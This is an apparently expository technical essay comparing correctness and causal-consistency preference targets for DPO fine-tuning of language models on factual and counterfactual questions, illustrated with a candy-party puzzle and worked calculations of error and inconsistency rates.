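# Correctness and causal consistency as preference targets in DPO fine-tuning

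## Background: fine-tuning on preferences and asking what would have happened

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair is marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like it. In DPO's original use, the marks reflected human preferences, such as for a better summary or a more helpful reply. When a question has a true answer, a computer program can do the marking, but someone has to decide what the program should reward. For questions about cause and effect, there are two obvious options. The program can reward each correct answer separately, or it can take two answers together, one about what happened and one about what would have happened otherwise, and reward them when they jointly get the causal relationship right. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual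 Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main direct comparison of the two.

### Written answers and compared answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If someone asks the model the same question ten times, it may therefore give ten different answers, some right and some wrong. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. Hüyük and colleagues set it high to get enough variety and drew ten answers to each question. The answers can be used for training. They also give a finer measurement than a single answer would, because they can show whether a model gets a question wrong three times in ten or every time.

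The older way to improve such a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone writes a good answer to each question, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. The model learns by imitation and never sees a bad answer labelled as bad. SFT therefore depends heavily on whoever writes the answers. Hüyük and colleagues had another language model, Llama 3 8B, write them. They prompted it with the question and the correct first word, "Yes" or "No", and it completed the sentence. They also point out that the written answers may be poor or very unlike what the model in training would produce, and that a developer without a stronger model may have no good source of answers.

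Comparisons avoid that problem, because the model supplies its own answers and the developer only has to say which is better. Before DPO, developers usually trained on comparisons using reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fine-tuned a model on written answers, then sampled pairs of answers from it and asked people to choose between them. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices as a score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single stage can replace the last two, with the language model learning directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025)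 describes the result as close to ordinary supervised learning. In practice this is roughly true, since training minimises one loss function over a fixed file of examples.

DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. For each pair of answers, the algorithm measures how much more or less probable the preferred answer has become than it was under the reference model, and does the same for the rejected answer. It then adjusts the parameters to raise the first quantity relative to the second. The adjustment is large when the rejected answer still scores higher on this measure, and small when the preferred answer already does. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. The developer also sets a number that controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference.

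This procedure works the same way whatever the preference labels represent. If they favor polite answers, the model becomes more polite. Rewarding correct answers therefore differs from rewarding causally consistent pairs of answers only in the data, that is, in which answers are compared and which one is labeled as preferred.

### A candy party

A causal model is a set of rules that state how some variables determine others. Hüyük and colleagues use a simple one with one cause and one effect, each either present or absent. Everything else that could make a difference is part of the context, which is one concrete case, such as one patient with her test results or one distribution of sweets. Once the context is fixed, the rules involve no randomness.

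An intervention directly sets the value of the cause in a model, overriding the rule that would normally determine it and leaving the context and every other rule unchanged. A factual question is about what happens in a context as described, while a counterfactual question is about what would happen in the same context if an intervention switched the cause to its opposite.

The running example in Hüyük and colleagues is a puzzle about a party. The host hands out candies to four guests, and each guest gets a random number from 1 to 12. The rules are these:

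- Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 candies.
- Bill is happy if he gets at least 6.
- Cory is happy if he gets at least 8, and also whenever Anna and Bill are both happy.
- Dave is happy if he gets at least 10, and also whenever Anna and Bill are both happy.

The cause of interest is whether Anna is happy, and the effect is whether Dave is happy. Suppose Anna gets 7 candies, Bill 9, Cory 3 and Dave 5. The factual question is whether Dave is happy. Anna needs at least 4 candies and Bill needs at least 6, so both are happy. That makes Dave happy too, although his 5 candies alone would not have been enough.

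The counterfactual question is whether Dave would be happy if Anna were not happy, in the puzzle's wording, "regardless of the candy distribution". Anna still has her 7 candies, and nobody else's share has changed. But Anna and Bill are no longer both happy, so Dave would need at least 10 candies of his own to be happy. He has only 5, so the answer is no.

Other distributions give other combinations. When Anna is actually unhappy, we suppose instead that she is happy. The table omits Cory's share because it never matters to Dave.

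| Candies (Anna, Bill, Dave) | Is Dave happy? | Supposition | Is Dave happy then? | Anna's happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 9, 5 | Yes | Anna is not happy | No | was necessary |
| 7, 9, 11 | Yes | Anna is not happy | Yes | was not necessary |
| 2, 9, 5 | No | Anna is happy | Yes | would have been sufficient |
| 2, 3, 5 | No | Anna is happy | No | would not have been sufficient |

Switching Anna's mood changes Dave's only when Bill has at least 6 candies and Dave has fewer than 10, which happens in 7 out of 16 cases on average. So a model that answered every factual question correctly, but ignored the supposition and repeated its factual answers to the counterfactual questions, would still get 9 in 16 of them right. A counterfactual error rate somewhat below one half therefore doesn't show that a model has followed the supposition.

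The candy-party question lists every number, so the solver just applies the rules again with one number changed. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reserves the word "counterfactual" for questions where the solver must first infer unstated facts from what happened, a step called abduction. Suppose the puzzle kept Dave's share secret and revealed only that Dave is happy and Bill is not. A good solver would infer that Dave has at least 10 candies, and would conclude that Anna's mood makes no difference to him. By that stricter standard, the original candy-party question is merely interventional, and training on such questions gives practice in the easier of the two skills. In the coding tests of *Executable Counterfactuals*, the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on interventional questions but scored under half on the ones that needed abduction.

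### Why train on counterfactual questions at all

Hüyük and colleagues started from the observation that Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, went wrong far more often on a counterfactual question than on the matching factual one. They gave the model the rule that six divides any number whose prime factors include both two and three, and asked whether some number N was divisible by six. The counterfactual question asked whether N would have been divisible by six if it had three as one of its prime factors and kept all its others. For 10, the factual answer is no and the counterfactual answer is yes. For 25, both answers are no. The counterfactual answer is yes exactly when N is even, so the arithmetic is no harder than in the factual question. They drew ten answers for every N from 1 to 100.

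González and Nori (2024), two members of the same research group, had already run nearly the same test on three other models, GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, they asked each model both questions ten times for each number from 1 to 50. GPT-3.5-turbo made almost no errors on the direct question, but its error rate passed 25% on the counterfactual one. GPT-4 had a low error rate on both.

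Hüyük and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between recall and reasoning. Text about which numbers are divisible by six is common, so a model can answer the factual question from memory, but text about whether 10 would be divisible by six if it had an extra factor is very rare. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a similar but more general explanation, that training text covers the factual part of the space of possible questions and very little of the counterfactual part, so a model can learn to approximate only the factual part. This is plausible, but the divisibility test alone can't establish it, because the counterfactual prompt is also longer and odder, and a small model might fail because of the wording.

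The gap between factual and counterfactual error rates also varies considerably between problems. Hüyük and colleagues also used three more realistic problems, and their appendix lists the error rates of Phi-3 mini before any fine-tuning. The model got 24% of factual questions and 29% of counterfactual ones wrong when choosing treatment for breast cancer patients, and 16% and 27% when diagnosing faults in a power line. In the third problem, a woman called Carla is downloading a large file, and in one comparison the model did better on the counterfactual question. It was wrong 47% of the time when asked whether the download would take more than two hours, but only 26% of the time when asked the same about a file twice the size. This is probably because, with the file sizes in that problem, about four in five of the doubled downloads do take more than two hours, so "yes" is a good guess.

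Large models have improved since then, and the tests have become harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests models on free-form explanations of how the consequences of a changed premise would unfold over many steps. The two strongest models it tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still far from perfect. The candy party, with its yes-or-no question about Dave, is much simpler and is better thought of as a simplified setting for experiments. It is small enough that a program can compute the right answer to every question, which makes automatic marking possible.

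Poor counterfactual answers would be reason enough to train on counterfactual questions, but Hüyük and colleagues had a second reason. People who ask about causes usually want to know about the relationship itself, such as whether Dave's happiness depended on Anna's. This is also where the two ways of marking differ. Hüyük and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in counting a cause as necessary when cause and effect both occurred and the effect would not have occurred without the cause. In the first distribution of the table, judging necessity requires both answers to be right. If a model gets the factual answer right and the counterfactual one wrong, its answers will imply that Dave would have been happy anyway. If it wrongly answers that Dave is unhappy, there is no effect to explain, so the question of necessity doesn't arise.

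Mistakes matter less in other contexts. If Anna is happy and Dave is not, the factual answer alone rules out necessity, since Dave has no happiness for hers to have been necessary for. If Anna is unhappy, the question of necessity does not arise, whatever the model answers. If Dave is unhappy too, we can instead ask whether her happiness would have been sufficient to cheer him up. How much a mistake matters therefore depends on the context in which it occurs and on the model's answer to the other question about the same party. An error rate that counts factual and counterfactual mistakes separately cannot capture this.

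A correctness target scores each answer alone and ranks an answer that matches the true outcome above one that doesn't. A causal-consistency target scores a factual and a counterfactual answer as a pair, and ranks a pair higher the closer it comes to implying the true causal relationship in that context.

The causal-consistency target compares the model's answers with the verdict that follows from the rules of the puzzle, so it needs an answer key just as much as the correctness target does. Its name is slightly misleading, because "consistent" suggests that a model only has to avoid contradicting itself. At the first party, for example, a model could answer that Dave is unhappy and that he would also be unhappy without Anna's good mood. These answers are compatible, but the target marks them down because they imply that Anna's mood makes no difference to Dave, when at that party it determines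 whether he is happy.

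## Measuring correct answers and causally consistent answers

### Error rates

A correctness target only needs a count of wrong answers. Hüyük and colleagues call the share of factual questions that a model gets wrong its factual error rate, and the share of counterfactual questions that it gets wrong its counterfactual error rate. Write Y for the true outcome in a context and Y′ for the true outcome with the cause switched, and put a hat on each for the model's answer. Then:

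- factual error rate = P(Ŷ ≠ Y)
- counterfactual error rate = P(Ŷ′ ≠ Y′)
- average error rate = the mean of the two

The probabilities are calculated over contexts and the ten sampled answers to each question. Because the models answer in sentences, another language model first converts each answer to yes or no.

These rates don't show which errors occur in the same context. A model that gets both questions right at half of all candy parties and both wrong at the other half has error rates of 50% throughout. So does a model that gets exactly one question right at every party, alternating between the two. But at parties where Anna and Dave are both happy, the first model is right about half the time about whether Anna's happiness was necessary for Dave's, and the second is never right. Hüyük and colleagues use this argument to motivate a different kind of score.

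### Necessity and sufficiency as averages

An obvious candidate was already available. Pearl defined two probabilities that describe how strongly an effect depends on a cause:

- The probability of necessity (PN) looks only at contexts where cause and effect both occurred. It is the share of them in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) looks only at contexts where neither occurred. It is the share of them in which the cause would have produced the effect.

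For the candy party we can work both out by hand. When Anna is happy, Dave is happy if Bill has at least 6 candies or Dave himself has at least 10, which has a probability of 11/16. Her mood makes the difference to his in 7/16 of cases, as in the background section. So PN is 7/11, or 64%. When Anna and Dave are both unhappy, Dave must have fewer than 10 candies, and cheering Anna up helps him only if Bill has at least 6. That makes PS 7/12, or 58%. (Hüyük and colleagues describe Anna's happiness as "more sufficient than necessary" for Dave's, but by these definitions it is slightly the other way round.)

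PN and PS are hard to calculate outside puzzles. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the same definitions and cites Pearl's examples of causal models that are specified only by probabilities and give a range for each number rather than an exact value. The candy party has fixed rules, so a program can compute what happens with and without the cause in every context and calculate both numbers by counting.

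González and Nori were the first to apply the two probabilities to language models. They computed PN and PS once from the true outcomes and once from a model's yes-or-no answers, and compared the results. In their divisibility problem, the contexts are the numbers from 1 to 400, and divisibility by three counts as the cause of divisibility by six. The true PN is 1, because no number is divisible by six without being divisible by three. The true PS is 0.50, because 134 of the 267 numbers not divisible by three are even. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. To check how much such estimates varied by chance, they resampled each model's answers 500 times and measured how many estimates fell within a given distance of the true values. Across three models and three problems, only GPT-4's estimates for divisibility overlapped the true pair of values.

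The two probabilities are still in use. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) includes them among the 18 query types on which it trains and tests models.

González and Nori also showed that a low error rate can flatter a model. They took the true counterfactual answers to the divisibility problem and flipped 5% of them at random. The estimated PN dropped from 1 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. When they flipped 20%, it went negative, which is impossible for a probability. The cause of this is their formula, which never looks at the two answers for the same number together. It subtracts one overall frequency from another:

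PN = [P(effect) − P(effect if the cause is removed everywhere)] / P(cause and effect both occur)

This is valid as long as the cause never prevents the effect. But the denominator is small, because only 66 of the 400 numbers are divisible by six. If 5% of all 400 numbers get a false "yes" in the second term, those 20 errors lower the estimate by 20/66, or almost a third. At 20%, there are 80 false answers, which is more than 66, so the estimate falls below zero.

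A few errors can therefore distort the estimate badly, but many errors can also leave it unchanged, which is more worrying for a training target. Suppose Anna and Dave are both happy at 100 parties, and her happiness was necessary at 64 of them. A model wrongly judges it unnecessary at ten of the 64 and wrongly judges it necessary at ten of the other 36. Its PN is still exactly right, at 64 out of 100, even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. GPT-2's results may contain a real case of this. On a problem about whether the sum of three integers is even, its PN was accurate but its PS was well off. It seems unlikely that a model that weak had understood necessity and failed only on sufficiency.

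González and Nori reported error rates alongside the probabilities, which would expose a model like this. But a reader then has to weigh several numbers against each other, and a training procedure needs a single number.

### A verdict for each context

Hüyük and colleagues solve this by checking each context separately instead of averaging. Every context gets a necessity label. If cause and effect both occurred, the label is "necessary" or "not necessary", depending on the counterfactual outcome. Otherwise it is "not applicable". A program computes the label once from the true outcomes and once from the model's two answers. The necessity inconsistency rate is the share of contexts where the two labels differ.

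The sufficiency inconsistency rate is defined the same way, for contexts where neither the cause nor the effect occurred. Each mistake adds to the rate, so mistakes in different contexts can't offset each other as they can in the probability of necessity (PN). A necessity inconsistency rate of zero guarantees a correct PN, but PN can also be correct when the rate is above zero.

Necessity and sufficiency leave some contexts out. If Anna is happy and Dave isn't, neither label applies, and a model that gets the factual answer right could say anything at all about the counterfactual without changing its score. Hüyük and colleagues therefore added two more labels, which they call absent necessity and absent sufficiency. Between them the four labels cover every combination of cause and effect:

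| Label | Applies when | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Anna happy, Dave happy | Would Dave be unhappy if Anna were not happy? |
| Absent necessity | Anna happy, Dave unhappy | Would Dave be happy if Anna were not? |
| Sufficiency | Anna unhappy, Dave unhappy | Would Dave be happy if Anna were? |
| Absent sufficiency | Anna unhappy, Dave happy | Would Dave be unhappy if Anna were happy? |

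The two "absent" labels indicate whether the cause prevents the effect. At the candy party, the cause never prevents the effect, so the true value is always "no" wherever these labels apply, but a model can still get them wrong.

The average inconsistency rate is the mean of the inconsistency rates for the four labels. The training reward for the causal-consistency target counts matches on the same labels.

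González and Nori use "factual inconsistency rate" and "counterfactual inconsistency rate" for what Hüyük and colleagues call error rates, which can confuse anyone reading both papers. Neither inconsistency rate is related to the four labels.

### What the average inconsistency rate adds up to

A mean of four rates, each built on a three-valued label, is hard to interpret intuitively, but it reduces to something much simpler.

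Go back to the party where Anna has 7 candies, Bill 9 and Dave 5. Dave is happy, and would not be if Anna were not happy. The program takes Anna's mood from the context and never asks the model about it. Since she is happy, both sufficiency labels are "not applicable" whatever the model answers, and only the two necessity labels can go wrong. The model has four possible pairs of answers:

| Is Dave happy? | Would he be if Anna were not? | Necessity label | Absent-necessity label | Wrong labels |
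|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (right) | No (right) | right | right | 0 |
| Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) | wrong | right | 1 |
| No (wrong) | No (right) | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | wrong | wrong | 2 |

The factual answer decides which of the two labels applies. If it is wrong, the label that should apply comes out as "not applicable", and the label that should be "not applicable" gets a value. Both are wrong at that point, and the counterfactual answer cannot rescue them or make things worse. If the factual answer is right, only one label is still at stake, and the counterfactual answer settles it. The same holds in every other context, with the sufficiency labels taking over when the cause is absent. Dividing by the four labels gives:

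average inconsistency rate = ½ × factual error rate + ¼ × share of contexts with a right factual and a wrong counterfactual answer

This follows arithmetically from the definitions, and we can check it against a published result. On the breast cancer problem, after supervised fine-tuning on both types of question, Hüyük and colleagues report a factual error rate of 1.64% and a counterfactual error rate of 0.08%. Half the factual rate is 0.82%, and the second term is at most a quarter of the counterfactual rate, or 0.02%. The average inconsistency rate must therefore be between 0.82% and 0.84%, and the reported figure is 0.84%.

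The formula weights errors oddly. When the factual answer is wrong, a wrong counterfactual answer adds nothing to the average. A wrong factual answer adds twice as much as a wrong counterfactual answer paired with a correct factual one. Hüyük and colleagues average the four rates because the average covers every way in which a cause can be necessary or sufficient, and because errors in different contexts can't cancel out. Both reasons are fair, but neither justifies counting factual errors double. The double weight is a by-product of how the labels are computed, since one wrong factual answer makes two labels wrong. You could defend it by arguing that someone who is wrong about what happened is asking the causal question about the wrong case.

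We can also rearrange the formula so that it starts from the average error rate:

average inconsistency rate = ½ × average error rate + ¼ × share of contexts with a wrong factual and a right counterfactual answer

In this form, the measure is half the average error rate plus a penalty for contexts where the model gets the counterfactual right and the facts wrong. A model that improves a lot on one of the two targets will therefore nearly always improve on the other.

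Because of the halving, the average inconsistency rate can never exceed 50%, even for a model that gets everything wrong. An average error rate of 20% and an average inconsistency rate of 12% therefore does not mean that a model is better at consistency than at correctness.

A low average inconsistency rate can also mislead. One model in the background section simply repeats its correct factual answers, so it gets 44% of the counterfactual questions about Dave wrong. Its average inconsistency rate is a quarter of that, about 11%, although it does no counterfactual reasoning. The older measures, PN and PS, are better here. The model's answers imply that Anna's mood never matters, so its PN and PS are both zero, while the true values are 64% and 58%. PN and PS are averages, so they hide errors that cancel, but they reveal one-sided errors like this one.

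### Three imagined models

To show how correctness and causal consistency come apart, Hüyük and colleagues imagine three models with the same average error rate, whose errors fall in different places:

- Factually Correct never gets a factual question wrong. All its errors are on counterfactual questions.
- Uniformly Correct makes errors at the same rate on both types of question, independently of each other.
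- Causally Consistent gets both questions in a context right or both wrong.

These models are placed in a simple world where the cause is present half the time and never prevents the effect. There is an equal chance that the effect never happens, always happens, or happens only when the cause is present, so the true probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both one half.

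Suppose the average error rate is 20% and the errors are spread evenly over all contexts. Factually Correct must then get 40% of counterfactual questions wrong, and its average inconsistency rate is a quarter of that, or 10%. Causally Consistent gets both answers wrong in 20% of contexts and never gets only the counterfactual wrong, so its average inconsistency rate is half of 20%, also 10%. Uniformly Correct's factual errors contribute the same 10%. It also gets a fifth of the counterfactual answers wrong in the 80% of contexts where its factual answer is right. These errors occur in 16% of all contexts and add 4 percentage points, for a total of 14%.

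| Model | Factual error | Counterfactual error | Average inconsistency (all four labels) | Mean of necessity and sufficiency only | Implied PN (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually Correct | 0% | 40% | 10% | 13.3% | 50% |
| Uniformly Correct | 20% | 20% | 14% | 15.3% | 53% |
| Causally Consistent | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 44% |

Errors cancel most completely in the last column. Factually Correct gets two in five counterfactual questions wrong but still implies exactly the right PN, because the true value is one half and errors in the two directions are therefore equally common. Hüyük and colleagues rightly call its good results on PN and PS a coincidence.

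The conclusion that Causally Consistent is the best of the three models, ahead even of models with much lower average error, rests on a plot of their necessity and sufficiency inconsistency rates. On the average of all four labels, however, it only ties with Factually Correct. The plot omits the two "absent" labels. A wrong factual answer spoils either necessity or sufficiency, along with the matching "absent" label, so the plot shows half of the labels it spoils. A lone wrong counterfactual answer spoils a single label, which in this imagined world is necessity or sufficiency two times out of three, so the plot shows two thirds of the labels spoiled this way. This tilts the comparison against Factually Correct, whose errors are all lone wrong counterfactual answers.

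With only those two labels, Causally Consistent at 20% average error does as well as Factually Correct at 15%. With all four, any reduction in Factually Correct's errors puts it ahead. Causally Consistent keeps its advantage over Uniformly Correct on either measure, so errors that coincide do less harm than the same number of errors scattered independently.

Causally Consistent's answers always show correctly whether Dave's happiness depends on Anna's, even when both answers are wrong. The correct answers differ if his happiness depends on hers and match if it doesn't, and flipping both preserves this. But where it does depend on hers, two wrong answers reverse the direction of the effect, implying that Anna's happiness makes Dave unhappy. The labels give no credit for correctly showing whether there is a dependence.

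Inverting the formula places real models on the same scale. The published rates for Phi-3 mini on the breast cancer problem before any fine-tuning imply that it got both questions wrong in 7.6% of contexts. Independent errors would have given 6.8%, so the model was close to Uniformly Correct.

*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) later used the two-label form of the measure, the necessity and sufficiency inconsistency rates, to compare models on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems. The rates were averaged over 50 random examples. OpenAI's o1 did best, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama models did worst. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat two small Phi-3 models on these rates, and the paper's comparison with numerical accuracy suggests that accuracy had ranked them differently. Without the two "absent" rates, it is hard to tell how much of such a difference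 in ranking comes from causal reasoning and how much from the choice of labels.

### Agreement with the truth and internal agreement

Every rate so far compares the model's answers with an answer key. A model's answers can also be compared with each other, without knowing which of them are true. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers, scores agreement with the truth (external validity) separately from agreement among the model's own estimates (internal consistency).

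The test of internal agreement compares several estimates of the same probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the share of all contexts where the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. For Anna and Dave, the PNS is the 7 in 16 from the background section. The test uses a larger candy party with eight guests, where the first guest's mood can affect the last guest's only through Celine's and then Daphne's. In such a party, provided happiness never causes unhappiness, the PNS from the first guest to the last equals the product of the PNS values for the steps in between. This gives four estimates of the same PNS, one from asking directly about the first and last guests and three from multiplying along different chains of steps.

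The test then ran as follows:

1. Ask a model many factual and counterfactual yes-or-no questions about pairs of guests.
2. Compute the PNS for each pair from its answers, 1,000 times over.
3. Compare each estimate with the true value. This gives external validity.
4. Compare each product with the model's own direct estimate. This gives internal consistency.

A model passed on a quantity if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the target. Maasch and colleagues tested seven models, all now old, and only o1 passed on both correctness and consistency. GPT-4o, when the prompt included two worked examples, was close to correct but inconsistent. On average, over 95% of its multiplied estimates were valid, but none of its direct estimates for the first and last guest were. It could handle the short links but failed on the long one, which isn't stated in the puzzle. The other models failed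 on both measures.

No model in the experiment was internally consistent and wrong, but it's easy to construct one. Maasch and colleagues describe a model that estimates the PNS at twice its true value, whether it answers directly or multiplies the steps. Its estimates agree perfectly, but they are all wrong. A simpler example is a model that answers that 12 is not divisible by two and three, and also that it is not divisible by six. Both answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other. Maasch and colleagues argue that such a model should be treated separately from one whose answers are inconsistent, because it has learned that the quantities must be equal. That is reasonable for diagnosing what went wrong, but a patient relying on the model's answers would still be misinformed.

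Under this division, causal consistency as Hüyük and colleagues define it belongs with agreement with the truth, despite its name. Internal agreement would be a very weak test for a single pair of yes-or-no answers. When Anna is happy, the rules allow Dave to be happy whether or not she is, happy only because she is, or unhappy whether or not she is. They exclude only the pair in which Dave is unhappy now but would be happy if Anna were not. A checker that doesn't work through the candy numbers can therefore reject only that pair.

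## Turning sampled answers into preference pairs under each target

Hüyük and colleagues give separate procedures for building DPO preference pairs under the correctness and causal-consistency targets. Both procedures sample 100 contexts for each cause and effect, and ten answers to each question.

### One question at a time

The procedure for the correctness target has five steps:

1. Draw a context at random, such as one distribution of candies. Work out from the rules whether the cause is present, whether the effect occurs, and whether it would occur with the cause switched.
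2. Fill in a template to get the factual and the counterfactual question for this context.
3. Put each question to the model ten times, in separate conversations.
4. Reduce every answer to yes or no.
5. For each question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and mark the right one as preferred.

In the party example from the background section, Anna gets 7 candies, Bill 9 and Dave 5. Dave is happy, but he would not be if Anna were not. If the model answers the factual question ten times, with six "yes" answers and four "no" answers, each of the six right answers is preferred to each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. In general, k right answers out of ten give k × (10 − k) pairs, with a maximum of 25 when the answers split evenly.

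DPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a factual answer is never paired with a counterfactual one. Nothing in the finished file shows that two of the questions were about the same party.

Every question ends with an instruction to be as concise as possible. For step 4, Hüyük and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the question and the answer, and prompted it to classify the answer's meaning in one word, "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE". The prompt doesn't include the true outcome, so Llama can interpret the answer without having to solve the puzzle. The program then compares Llama's label with the true outcome. Llama has no third option, so it also labels hedged or confused answers as positive or negative.

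An occasional misreading does limited harm. If Llama misreads one of the six right answers as a "no", the program forms 25 pairs, and in five of them it prefers one right answer to another. The program would prefer a wrong answer to a right one only if Llama misread both a right answer and a wrong one on the same question. But a single mistake can create nine pairs from a question that the model always answers correctly, and those pairs can only teach it to prefer one wording to another. Llama also reads the answers in the tests, so a model could learn phrasing that suits Llama and the tests would not show it.

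All pairs count equally in training, so questions that supply more pairs count more. A question the model gets right five times in ten supplies 25 pairs, and one it gets right nine times in ten supplies 9. The model therefore trains mostly on the questions where its answers vary most.

### Earlier uses of the correctness recipe

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ranked a model's own longer texts by how true they were and trained on the rankings with DPO. They did this soon after DPO appeared, and before the approach was used for causal questions. The researchers had Llama models with 7 billion parameters write ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, and six answers to each of a set of medical questions. GPT-3.5 split every text into separate claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. A text's score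 was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The researchers compared every two texts written for the same prompt, preferred the one with the higher score and dropped ties. Because a share can take many values, ten biographies can give up to 45 pairs, almost twice as many as ten yes-or-no answers can give.

The fine-tuned Llama 2's share of wrong claims was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than the official chat version's. In a second variant, Tian and colleagues scored each claim by the model's own confidence in it instead of using Wikipedia, an early case of training on internal agreement. *FLAME* (2024) also used DPO on factuality pairs and reported more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

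In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied the recipe to problems with a single right answer, which are much closer to the candy party. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 step-by-step solutions to each school maths problem in GSM8K. A solution counted as right if its final answer matched the answer key, regardless of its steps. They formed about ten pairs per problem, each preferring a right solution to a wrong one, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with new solutions from the improved model. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four.

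Pang and colleagues, however, added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred solution. Plain DPO on the first-round pairs reached only 61.8%. Hüyük and colleagues use DPO without such a term and sample only once, from the untrained model, so their version of the correctness target is the simplest available.

Later work has extended the recipe by repeating the cycle of sampling, marking and training, and by adding a term to the DPO loss. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, lists five papers from 2024 and 2025 that repeat the cycle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers the method of Pang and colleagues in its review questions, and explains the extra term by saying that a model trained with plain DPO can learn to tell right reasoning from wrong without learning to reason correctly.

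The other approach is to label smaller pieces of an answer. When a long text is preferred, DPO makes all of it more likely relative to the rejected text, including any false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels the correctness of each sentence and trains only on the true sentences of the preferred text and the false sentences of the rejected one. The same problem arises with dialogues that contain two answers.

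### Two questions in one dialogue

The procedure for the causal-consistency target begins with the same kind of context and the same two questions, but puts them to the model together:

1. Ask the factual question and keep the answer.
2. Ask the counterfactual question in the same conversation, with the first question and answer still in view.
3. Repeat this until there are ten dialogues, and reduce both answers in each to yes or no.
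4. Score each dialogue by how many of the four labels from the measurement section its two answers get right.
5. Take every two dialogues with different scores, and mark the one with the higher score as preferred.

In Hüyük and colleagues' algorithm, the counterfactual answer comes second and depends on the first, although they describe the model as answering the two questions "simultaneously". If the model has just written that Dave is happy, that sentence is in its input when it responds to the supposition about Anna.

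The printed algorithm marks a dialogue as preferred if its score is higher than or equal to another's, but the equation in the main text requires a strictly higher score. The "or equal" looks like a slip. Read literally, it would pair equally scored dialogues in both directions and pair each dialogue with itself. The text around the equation describes only preferring higher rewards to lower ones, so the strict rule is clearly intended.

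The counts below use the strict rule.

The score is four minus the number of wrong labels, which the measurement section worked out: none if both answers are right, one if only the factual answer is right, and two if the factual answer is wrong. Write F = 1 if the factual answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and C likewise for the counterfactual answer:

- consistency score = 2 + F + F × C
- simple count of right answers = F + C

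The 2 is the same for every dialogue, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The only real difference is that a right counterfactual answer always earns a point under the simple count, but earns one under the consistency score only if the factual answer is also right.

At the party with 7, 9 and 5 candies, where the right answers are yes and no, the four possible dialogues come out like this:

| Is Dave happy? | Would he be if Anna were not? | What this implies about Anna's happiness | Consistency score | Simple count |
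|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (right) | No (right) | Dave's depends on it | 4 | 2 |
| Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) | It makes no difference | 3 | 1 |
| No (wrong) | No (right) | It makes no difference | 2 | 1 |
| No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | It makes Dave unhappy | 2 | 0 |

The two middle dialogues have one right answer each, so they tie on the number of right answers, but the consistency score ranks the one with the right factual answer higher. The bottom two have the same consistency score, although only one contains a right answer.

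This is an odd way to grade causal claims because the score in effect ranks dialogues by the factual answer first, and uses the counterfactual answer only to separate those that got the facts right. The two middle dialogues both wrongly claim that Anna's mood doesn't matter to Dave, yet they get different scores. The bottom two get the same score because both have the wrong factual answer, even though one is coherent and the other describes something that the rules of the puzzle exclude at any party.

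The consistency target puts the dialogue that gets only the counterfactual right at the bottom. The defence of counting factual errors double would also apply to this order, since a model that is wrong about the facts is answering the counterfactual question for the wrong case. But people who ask what would have happened often already know what did happen. Someone who can see that Dave is happy doesn't need the factual answer, and would be better served by the dialogue ranked last.

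It also does not specifically reward the hypothetical Causally Consistent model, which gets either both answers right or both wrong. When that model is wrong, its dialogue falls into the lowest group, below a dialogue in which only the counterfactual answer is wrong.

### Ten dialogues at one party

Suppose the model produces ten dialogues at this party. Three get both answers right, three get only the factual answer right, two get only the counterfactual answer right, and two get both wrong. In total, the factual answer is right six times and the counterfactual answer five times.

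If separate conversations had the same success rates, the correctness target would give 6 × 4 = 24 factual pairs and 5 × 5 = 25 counterfactual pairs, or 49 in total. Under the consistency target, each of the three fully right dialogues ranks above the seven others, which gives 21 pairs. Each of the three with only the factual answer right ranks above the four lowest dialogues, which gives another 12, for a total of 33 dialogue pairs.

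Scoring the same ten dialogues by a simple count would give 31. The next table shows where the two rules agree.

| Dialogues compared | Possible pairs | Preferred by consistency score | Preferred by simple count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right / factual only | 9 | Both right | Both right |
| Both right / counterfactual only | 6 | Both right | Both right |
| Both right / both wrong | 6 | Both right | Both right |
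| Factual only / both wrong | 6 | Factual only | Factual only |
| Factual only / counterfactual only | 6 | Factual only | Tie, no pair |
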